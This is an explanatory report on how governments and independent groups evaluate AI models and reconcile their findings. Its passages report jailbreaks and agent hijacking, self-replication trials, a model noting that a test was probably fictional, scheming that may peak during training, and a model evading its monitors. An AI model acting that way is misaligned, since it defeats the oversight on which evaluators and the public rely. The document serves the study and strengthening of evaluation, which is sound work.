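### The tests of Claude and o1

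In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and share research, model access and staff. They published reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and on o1 in December. Both models are long out of date, but there are few other cases of two governments examining the same unreleased model.

The US and UK institutes each ran their own tests and discussed their methods and how to interpret the results. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) therefore called the work on Claude parallel testing. The Claude tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Only the US institute published its biology findings. The o1 report left out safeguards.

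The institutes' hacking tests allow the closest comparison. Both counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The US institute used Cybench, which has 40 tasks from public competitions. The UK institute used 47 tasks, 32 of them private, and sorted them by difficulty.

| Model | Test | Score | Best model used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | British, technical non-expert level | 90% | 82% |
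| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | British, apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | American, Cybench | 32.5% | 35% |
| o1 | British, technical non-expert level | 79% | 90% |
| o1 | British, apprentice level | 46% | 46% |
| o1 | American, Cybench | 45% | 35% |

The British and American institutes gave opposite impressions of each model. The new Claude beat the best comparison model in the British tests but not in the American one, while o1 did so only in the American test.

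The disagreement about Claude is tiny, because the scores differ by only one task in each test. On Cybench, scores of 32.5% and 35% correspond to 13 and 14 solved tasks. In Britain's test, the new Claude solved five of the 14 apprentice-level tasks and its predecessor solved four.

The disagreement about o1 is harder to dismiss. o1 solved 18 Cybench tasks against 14 for the best comparison model, yet fell 11 points behind on Britain's easier tasks. Perhaps o1 was better at the kind of problem that Cybench contains. The early version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and both institutes adapted their software to compensate. If one institute did this better, the same defect would have lowered o1's score more in the other country's tests. Nobody seems to have established which explanation is right, but a reader with only one country's results would not have known about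 the disagreement.

On safeguards, the institutes agreed that Claude was easy to misuse. A jailbreak that British staff had written for the previous version worked on 77.8% of harmful requests at the first attempt and 97.8% within five. American staff also got answers to most harmful requests. But both institutes took requests from the same public dataset, and British staff had written or modified two of the four attacks the Americans used. Sharing attacks probably made the testing more effective, but the agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be.

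Both reports describe the findings as preliminary and warn against treating them as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release. The institutes had limited time and had tuned their software for the Claude models in particular. The margins of error in the o1 report reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not from the design of the software, which may matter just as much.

The US and UK institutes have continued to cooperate. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested several versions of its classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks, before Anthropic released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The institutes found weaknesses both before and after release. If they published which weaknesses each found independently, readers could estimate how often one misses a weakness that the other finds.

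In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3. Britain also has agreements with Germany and Australia, which give it other partners if CAISI's silence continues, though neither country can replace CAISI's links with other American agencies.

### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

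The network began with a pilot led by Singapore, Britain and the United States. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its abilities in several languages, and whether it invented facts absent from a supplied text.

Singapore then led a larger exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Institutes from nine members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and an AI judge assessed the answers.

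The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied with the language and the type of harm. A model could therefore appear more dangerous in translation when only the grading had become worse. Literal translation also caused problems, because a request that is plainly criminal in one culture may be obscure in another. The participants recommended adapting prompts to the local culture, testing the judge's instructions more thoroughly and giving human graders clearer rules.

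A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants were mainly interested in problems of method rather than the models' scores. Adan and colleagues criticised the exercise for having a lead institute score the tasks that Kenya had designed.

These exercises improve coverage more than they check anyone's accuracy. Kenya's institute can notice a bad Kiswahili translation that Japan's would miss, but if only one institute understands a language, the others cannot easily check its grading. A better check would be for two institutes with speakers of the same language, such as Canada's and France's, to grade the same answers separately and publish how often they disagree.

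#### Agreeing on how to measure

In July 2026, after its members met in Seoul, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance for outside evaluators who use existing tests graded by software. It advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before choosing a test, record what each test claims to measure, and inspect its questions by hand where possible. If an AI model does the grading, they should compare a representative sample of its decisions with human judgements.

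The guidance separates two parts of comparability that people often combine. Evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria, but they need not always obtain the answers in the same way. An evaluator should use the same prompt for every model when testing whether that prompt suits one model better than another, but may need a different prompt for each when measuring the most each model can do. Two countries could therefore both follow the guidance and publish different scores for the same model because they were trying to learn different things.

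The document leaves out much of what matters for catastrophic risk, including attacks on safeguards, models' inclination to misbehave, and studies of whether AI helps people do dangerous things. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but refers readers elsewhere for the special difficulties of testing them. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so members can agree that a model scored 60% but disagree about whether that score indicates danger.

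Common guidance makes results easier to compare and lets new institutes avoid repeating old mistakes. But because the guidance builds on an American document, any blind spot in that document could spread to ten governments. The members reduce this risk somewhat by letting evaluators choose their own tests.

### American tests of Chinese models

An institute's independence is hardest to judge when it evaluates a rival country's products. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the American institute, CAISI, to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to look for security flaws and foreign influence. In September 2025, CAISI reported on three DeepSeek models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed American dominance.

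The report found serious weaknesses, and a politician's enthusiasm does not make those findings false. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work.

Later reports are more detailed and less one-sided. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from a Beijing company. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results for Kimi K3.

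| Model and date of report | Ability | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Weak against jailbreaks and hijacking; one American model cost 35% less for similar performance |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Best Chinese model so far; beat GPT-5 in one maths test | Heavily censored in Chinese |
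| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to an American model from six months earlier | No known public attack hijacked it; answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with Britain) | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated network attack; best American models averaged 28.5 | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

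#### How a score becomes "eight months"

CAISI treats models as students and test questions as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, so that the chance of a correct answer is:

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then converts θ to a scale on which a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI plotted such scores against release dates, fitted a trend line for each country's best models, and measured the delay between the lines.

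How far DeepSeek's V4 Pro appears to trail American models depends on the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own report put it level with American models that were about two months old. On a maths competition in CAISI's suite, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's private software test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer that reported mainly tests like the maths competition could honestly claim near-parity.

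CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly. Both steps are good answers to a charge of bias, although CAISI still decided which subjects to include and gave each equal weight.

Small choices in how a test is set up also change the scores. GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse in maths without a prompt that its developer recommended, so CAISI used the prompt. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report, with a standard error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3. The difference is too small to matter for policy, but it probably reflects some change in the set-up rather than chance.

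#### Bias and independent checks

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It observes that CAISI's V4 Pro report shows the gap between the US and China widening, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. In July 2026, UK AISI found the gap narrowing. It reported that V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025.

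The three findings are compatible because CAISI combined five subjects, Artificial Analysis used its own mix of tests, and the British compared open with closed models on hacking alone. The two governments agreed on hacking, where they measured nearly the same thing. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier, and that gap is within the range the British found.

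China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in the result, but its figure may be consistent with an eight-month gap. If both countries' models score above 90% on a test, a few percentage points may represent many months of progress.

CAISI's comparisons of safeguards need more careful interpretation. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might use in its online service, while the American models had their developers' filters switched on. The comparison is fair for a company that runs GLM-5.2 itself, and for a criminal who downloads it. It is less informative about people who use Z.ai's own service, as CAISI acknowledges.

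National interest may influence which questions evaluators ask more than the scores they report. CAISI measures whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party claims, but its instructions did not include an equivalent test of American political influence. A reader in Brazil or Indonesia might want both tests. Still, CAISI has published several results that help Chinese companies, including V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which suggests that discrediting them is not its only aim.

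Britain's name on the Kimi K3 report makes it harder to dismiss as American propaganda. But the institutes published one set of results, so readers can't tell whether they would have reached the same figures separately. The joint test was also limited, since the overall estimate of K3's hacking ability came from a single set of 41 tasks and K3 completed the simulated attack in only one of ten attempts.

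Officials and lobbyists may want assessments faster than evaluators can produce them. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report urges the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each major Chinese model within 72 hours and to coordinate a response with allies. The Kimi K3 assessment took a week even with a reduced set of tests, and the GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after that model's release. A three-day assessment would have to rely mostly on standard tests.

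Good evidence may also change few minds. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, but Americans still describe China as catching up because they respond more to perceived threats than to test scores. In November 2026, a joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment and warned that they might differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. That may be true, but someone who accepts it can take a bad result as proof of danger and still dismiss a good one by concluding that the test was inadequate.

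### What Chinese evaluators publish

Chinese researchers have reported dangers in Chinese models as well as foreign ones. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether models could make a running copy of themselves without human help. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. OpenAI and Google had reported the lowest level of risk for their own, more capable models.

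This was partly a disagreement about what counts as replication. The Fudan models could reach their own files and only had to start a second copy on a computer they already controlled, which is much easier than the replication METR had studied. The Fudan result was still useful because it showed that fairly weak models could already complete one step towards replication easily. In Fudan's tests, the Chinese model also got the more alarming score, which is the opposite of what national bias would predict.

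Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also develops models, tested Chinese and American systems in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It examined seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and deception, and set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. The models tested are now old, but the method is similar enough to Western safety frameworks that a foreign evaluator could repeat the tests and compare results. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, also publishes regular comparisons of models from Chinese, American and European companies.

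The same model behaviour can pass an evaluation in one country and fail one in another. An official Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires generative AI services to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions they should not answer, and its list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". A model that declines to discuss a banned political subject meets this standard, but an American evaluator may record the refusal as censorship. Averaging the two verdicts would be meaningless, so both evaluators need to publish their questions and the model's answers.

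Access is also unequal. American evaluators can download many leading Chinese models and run them without the developers' permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their main models in mainland China, and Chinese institutes have no known access to them before release. The most capable American systems therefore get less foreign scrutiny than their Chinese rivals.

When a model recognizes that it is being tested, its behavior can mislead evaluators in either country. In one test Chow describes, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

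### Two drug regulators and the same evidence

Companies that want to sell a new medicine in America and Europe need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and, in most cases, from the European Commission on the advice of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (2020), Mwango Kashoki and colleagues from the FDA and EMA compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications. The agencies agreed on 91% at first, and on 98% after companies resubmitted applications or asked for another review.

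The most common reason the regulators disagreed was that they drew different conclusions about whether a drug worked, sometimes from the same trials. The next most common was that companies had given them different clinical data. A second regulator can therefore add a second judgement or additional evidence, and readers need to know which it has added.

High agreement does not show that both agencies were right. US and European regulators both approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. If two agencies each approved 90% of applications and their decisions were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree 82% of the time. Companies also tend to drop hopeless drugs before applying, which raises approval rates at both agencies. The agencies exchange confidential information, which may correct mistakes but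 also makes their decisions less independent.

The disagreements can be valuable. In the early 1960s, Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept asking for better safety evidence on thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Her refusal to approve it spared most American families the severe birth defects it caused elsewhere. In 2010 the EMA recommended suspending the diabetes drug Avandia because of evidence that it might damage the heart, while the FDA restricted it to patients with few alternatives and later removed most of the restrictions. Doctors learned from the split that the evidence was uncertain, which a single decision might have hidden.

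Separate reviews also take time. Mark Lythgoe and colleagues (2022) compared 89 cancer treatments that both American and European regulators approved between 2010 and 2019. The United States approved 95% of them first, and European approval followed a median of 241 days later. European patients waited longer for drugs that worked, but European reviewers could sometimes learn from American experience. With a similar delay between reviews, an AI model could fall behind the frontier before the second review was finished.

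The regulators save effort on factory inspections instead. Under an agreement that came fully into force for human medicines in 2019, each side can rely on the other's inspections of drug manufacturers. They assessed each other's inspectorates first, and they can still carry out their own inspections. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. This division seems sensible, because national values matter less in judging whether a factory follows agreed manufacturing rules than in judging whether a drug's benefits justify its risks.

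### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators went further and largely relied on the first country's certification. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX 8 in March 2017, and its European counterpart, EASA, accepted the aircraft later that month. Under their agreement, the authority in the manufacturer's country does most of the examining, and the other concentrates on selected points.

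The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. In October 2019, a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete, integrated function, and that the FAA knew too little about it to assess it independently. Foreign authorities that relied on the FAA therefore had the same gap in their assessments. On MCAS, their approvals depended heavily on the FAA, which depended on Boeing, so there were fewer independent examinations than the number of approvals implied.

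Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. After the second, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union did so the next day, while the FAA still saw no basis for acting. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. The foreign regulators didn't yet have a full explanation, but they had the power to act and less reason to protect the FAA's earlier decision or Boeing's reputation.

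EASA then insisted on its own review of the design. The FAA cleared the modified aircraft in November 2020, and EASA followed in January 2021 with some added requirements. For example, it let pilots silence a false stall warning that might distract them, and it temporarily banned the autopilot for certain precise landings. China's regulator approved the modifications only in December 2021.

EASA's review took about two more months and changed relatively little, so those changes alone might not justify the delay. However, Boeing and the FAA knew that EASA would examine the repair, which may have led them to improve it beforehand. Passengers also had more reason to trust the second approval because it rested on separate work.

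### When to accept another country's test

Under mutual recognition, an authority accepts another country's results instead of repeating the test. Suppose two authorities each miss 10% of dangerous products, and their misses are independent. If both examine every product, 1% of dangerous products pass both. If the second accepts the first's approvals, 10% pass, even though each of these has two certificates. If the second fully re-examines a random fifth, 8.2% pass.

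The second authority can do better by choosing what to re-examine. If half of the first authority's misses involve new features, and the second re-examines all of those features, the share that passes both falls to 5.5%. For an aircraft, that would mean examining MCAS closely and accepting the first country's tests of familiar parts. This works only if the manufacturer and the first authority are honest about what is new.

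AI institutes could most safely share measurements. One institute might run a set of hacking tasks and give another the full records, the test harness and the scoring rules. The second could recheck a random sample, then spend the rest of its time testing with a different method or in a different language. It should set its own threshold for acceptable risk, because a government with weak hospitals or poorly defended networks may reasonably worry about a model that another government accepts.

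Recognition would need to expire when the model changes, and AI models usually change much sooner than aircraft designs do. The second country should also be free to reopen the question without first proving its partner wrong, because otherwise diplomatic courtesy could delay a warning.

A public certificate should list the authority that ran each test and the authorities that accepted the result. If five countries accept one British evaluation, a buyer in a sixth country learns that five governments trust the British institute, but still has evidence from only one evaluation of the model.

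## Duplicated tests, gaps and conflicting findings

Without a public record of who ran each test, evaluators often don't know what the others have checked. Each may hope somebody else will do the slow, expensive work, such as reading thousands of pages of transcripts by hand.

### Hoping somebody else will check

Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* as a game in which everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does a burdensome task, but each would rather leave it to another. Guha (2020) notes in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* that expert panels can face the same problem, because members can rely on a colleague who pays more attention.

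Suppose n evaluators examine one model. Each gains V if anyone finds a danger, and checking costs it c, which is less than V. For simplicity, assume that anyone who checks finds the danger. In the symmetric equilibrium, all evaluators check with the same probability, p, and none could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

An evaluator that checks gets V − c. One that doesn't check gets V unless the other n − 1 evaluators also fail to check, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n − 1). Evaluators will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same on average:

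V − c = V × [1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1)]

This simplifies to (1 − p)^(n − 1) = c/V. The probability that nobody checks is (1 − p)^n, so raising both sides to the power n/(n − 1) gives:

(c/V)^(n/(n − 1))

The table uses a cost of one-fifth of V.

| Evaluators | Chance that each one checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 55% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13.4% |
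| 10 | 16% | 16.7% |

In this model, a single evaluator is safer than any larger group, because it has nobody else to rely on.

Large groups are more likely to produce a volunteer than the theory predicts. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less often as groups grew, as the theory predicts. But Guha reports that beyond a certain size, larger groups in their experiment and several others were less likely to have no volunteer. In one experiment she cites, where volunteering cost a quarter of the benefit, people volunteered 51.4% of the time in pairs and 25.9% of the time in groups of six. If they chose independently, about 24% of pairs and 17% of groups of six had no volunteer. The formula gives 6% and 19%, so its figure for pairs was far too low, and it wrongly predicted that the larger groups would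 fail more often.

Guha's explanation is that some people assume the worst about everyone else and always volunteer. One such evaluator would be enough to solve the problem. Nobody seems to have measured whether AI evaluators shirk in this way, and the experiments are a reason not to assume they do.

Evaluators can also remove the temptation by agreeing on how to divide the work. Two teams studying the same transcripts could each take a random half, report how many they read by hand, and recheck a few from the other team's half.

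Credit for finding a danger first can reverse the effect of group size. Suppose the first evaluator to report the danger also gains K in reputation or donations, and everyone who checks has an equal chance of being first. If all n evaluators check, each can expect K/n in credit. When K/n is more than the cost of checking, c, they will all check, and each extra evaluator adds another chance to catch something the others missed. With five evaluators and the same cost as before, this requires K to be greater than V. A smaller reward still helps, and if K is two-fifths of V, the chance that nobody checks falls from 13.4% to about 2.4%.

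An evaluator that searches carefully for a month and finds nothing gets little credit. A race to be first may also encourage hasty reports. Donors could correct for this by paying for thorough work whatever the result, provided somebody checks that the evaluator did it.

### How extra safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan (2004) argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could make the facilities less secure. An additional guard might be an insider who helps thieves, so the safeguard itself would cause the failure ("common-mode error"). Guards may also rely on one another to stay alert ("social shirking"), and managers who feel safer may take greater risks ("overcompensation").

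All three problems could occur in AI evaluation. Each additional evaluator that holds confidential records or dangerous test material is another possible source of leaks. Shirking would happen if each evaluator left a test for the others to run, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Overcompensation would happen if a developer did less of its own testing because it expected outsiders to catch any problems.

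Suppose a developer produces 100 dangerous models and its only outside evaluator misses 30 of them. Adding a second evaluator with some of the same blind spots might reduce the number missed to 21. But if the developer then became careless and produced 150 dangerous models, about 32 would get through. To guard against this, evaluators could ask whether a developer has cut its own testing since they started evaluating its models.

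In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible but not how often it occurs. In *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, Bunn replied that Sagan's arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought, as Sagan acknowledged. Adding guards could still bring a substantial benefit, and so could adding evaluators.

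### Popular risks and neglected ones

Evaluators may also concentrate on the same few risks. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) listed six outside evaluators of frontier AI, three of which studied deception and only one of which studied biological risks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that evaluators working with the leading developers focused on extreme dangers and neglected harms that arise as AI interacts with political and economic life. The list is three years old, but evaluators still have reasons to choose subjects that already have tests, donors and public attention.

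Some risks can go untested even when evaluators don't favor popular ones. If five evaluators each pick one of five equally important risks at random, they leave about 1.6 risks untested on average. If each evaluator instead has a 50% chance of picking one popular risk, and the other four are equally likely, the average rises to about 2.1. With a shared list of who is testing what, they could cover all five.

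Evaluators neglected the training of models until recently. According to MINT Research's round-up *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that evaluators nearly always tested the finished model, even though a tendency to scheme against the developer might peak partway through training and then become hidden. Apollo had found some evidence that behaviour changes during training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version of an OpenAI model sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack excluded training, but OpenAI's November agreements now cover some of it.

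Sometimes evaluators know about a gap but don't have time to fill it. Suppose evaluators get ten days before a release, and one engineer at the developer sets up access for three of them in turn, taking three days for each. The first evaluator gets seven days to test, the second gets four and the third gets one. If all three could use the same set-up, each would get seven days, but a fault in it would affect them all.

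Specialists are harder to share. If two evaluators hire the same biosecurity consultant, their reports are less independent than they look. Starting evaluations earlier would relieve some of the time pressure. Apollo argues that outsiders can examine a training run in progress without delaying the release.

### Secrets that keep evaluators apart

Confidentiality agreements can prevent evaluators from recognising a danger that their combined findings could reveal. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is evading its monitors, and would intervene at 40%. One evaluator finds gaps in the monitoring records, and another finds that training rewarded concealment. Each finding is three times as likely if the model is evading its monitors as if it isn't. Either finding alone raises the probability to 25%. If the two are independent pieces of evidence, together they raise it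 to 50%, so the official would intervene only after seeing both.

A developer could prevent this by signing one agreement with all its evaluators that lets them discuss evidence among themselves. A flaw that affects several companies is harder to handle. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop where Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw that affects both a model's developer and the businesses that build on it. Another speaker proposed adapting the rules security researchers follow when they report software flaws. Such rules could also let an evaluator warn a second developer without revealing the first developer's secrets.

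Evaluators also have good reasons to keep their tests secret from developers. If test questions get into a model's training data, the model may learn to handle those questions without becoming any safer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study as strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had trained on benchmark data. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's ordinary service has to send its questions to the developer, which may record them by accident even if it has promised not to. Sharing a test with other evaluators creates more ways for it to leak.

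An evaluator could keep its questions secret by running the model on its own computers, but developers guard the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights in unprotected form for this purpose.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

In the summer of 2026, Google let two organisations test its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model without giving them the weights or seeing their questions. The non-profit OpenMined supplied the software. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model first, followed by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's co-founder, Brundage, writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the non-profit aims to make outside auditing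 of frontier AI "effective and universal".

| Participant | What it contributed | What the design hid from it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The weights and the code that runs them | The evaluators' prompts and the model's responses |
| AVERI | Encryption of the prompts; decryption and grading of the responses | The weights |
| MLCommons, an industry and research group | Prompts for AVERI's test that no model had ever processed | The weights |
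| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Its own private prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore | The weights |

MLCommons' prompts covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Both tests ran in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues explain the principle with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a program that compares two numbers and run it in an enclave. Each enters a balance, and the program outputs only the answer.

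The millionaires need to know that the enclave is running the agreed program, and hardware attestation lets them check. The chip produces a report containing a cryptographic fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Each millionaire compares the fingerprint with the one they expect, and sends their data only if the two match.

A real evaluation is harder because both sides have code they want to hide. The design lets each side redact parts of its code if the hidden parts use only approved operations that can't send data out of the enclave. Both sides must approve the code before it runs and decide beforehand who receives the results.

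Attestation gave the evaluators evidence that the enclave was genuine and running the expected software, but this evidence had gaps. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite with openly available components, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or confirm that the code used only approved operations. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to check its fingerprint, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

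The last gap seems the most serious. An enclave is supposed to stay secure unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire, but here the cloud provider was Google, from which the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write on Google's behalf that the company cannot see the prompts. There is no sign that Google saw them, but the technical report supports a weaker claim, because evaluators still had to trust the company to some extent. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would reduce this problem.

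The public learned how the method works but almost nothing about Gemini. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale numerical results, and nobody published a safety score. Flash-Lite was also the smallest and cheapest kind of model in an old family and fit on a single graphics chip, whereas larger models would need many connected enclaves. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation below 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

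Secrecy also makes an evaluator's mistakes harder to find. Google couldn't see the responses, so it couldn't point out any that AVERI had graded wrongly. A second evaluator could regrade a sample of them. Customers would also need proof that they are using the model that the evaluators tested. Such proof appears feasible with current methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on ways to verify claims about AI.

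The same technology might help evaluators compare findings. Two of them could enter their verdicts on the same cases into an enclave that released only the number of disagreements, though they would still have to talk to find out why they disagreed.

### When two sound evaluations disagree

Suppose one team finds that a model completes 8 of 40 dangerous tasks, or 20%, and another finds that it completes 14 of 40 different ones, or 35%. If the safety limit is 25%, the model passes one evaluation and fails the other. Two equally good tests of this size would differ by at least 15 percentage points about 13% of the time by chance alone, so it makes sense to run more tasks before looking for a mistake in either evaluation.

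If the gap remains after 400 tasks each, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The teams should first confirm that they tested the same version of the model and meant the same thing by "dangerous". Then each can run the other's tasks with both sets of software. The results might look like this:

| | First team's software | Second team's software |
|---|---|---|
| First team's tasks | 20% | 34% |
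| Second team's tasks | 21% | 35% |

Nearly all the difference here comes from the software. If the scores had changed between the rows instead, the difference would have come from the tasks. If neither exchange made much difference, the teams might be grading answers differently, which they could test by grading the same answers without seeing each other's marks.

Whether a regulator should average two conflicting results depends on what the tests were meant to find out. If one team gets a model to carry out a cyberattack and the other can't, the successful demonstration should usually count for more, provided the model didn't use a leaked answer. The same goes for a jailbreak that works. But one striking case can't show how often a model misbehaves unprovoked. For that, the regulator needs to know which test is more like ordinary use.

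OpenAI and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could settle their disagreement about falsified records by going through the investigators' 96 cases together and stating which log each one affected.

When evaluators disagree about a model, its developer can quote the more favorable report, say that experts disagree, and release the model before the disagreement is resolved. It can also offer to settle the matter with a third evaluation and choose the evaluator itself. A regulator can prevent this by deciding before the tests what happens if the results conflict. For instance, the developer might have to keep extra safeguards in place until a third evaluator, chosen by someone else, reports. A fixed deadline for that report would limit how long the developer has to keep the safeguards if the alarm turns out to be false.

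### One core test and several separate methods

Many conflicts would disappear if all evaluators used the same test, and speakers at the Stanford workshop generally wanted more standardisation. A shared test makes results easier to compare, but it also makes evaluators more likely to make the same errors, which removes some of the benefit of having several evaluators.

A simple model shows how large this trade-off can be. Two developers each have four evaluators of their own, and each evaluator's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points. Flaws in the test's design cause 64% of the error variance, and differences in how teams run it cause the other 36%. Evaluators who use the same test share its design flaws, which shift both developers' scores by the same amount.

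| What the four evaluators do | Typical error for one model's risk | Typical error for the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Each uses its own method | 5.0 points | 7.1 points |
| All use the same test | 8.5 points | 4.2 points |
| One runs a shared core test, and three use their own methods | 5.0 points | 5.9 points |

The first two columns of figures assume that readers average all four estimates. For the gap in the last row, the core test and the average of the other three methods each count for half.

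If everyone uses the same test, readers can tell fairly well which model is riskier, but they know less about how dangerous either one is. The mixed arrangement is as accurate about a single model as four separate methods, and makes it easier to compare developers. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, and the core test would help less if its flaw affected the two models differently. Still, the arrangement seems a sensible default. Evaluators could run one common test on every frontier model and leave the rest to teams that choose their own methods.

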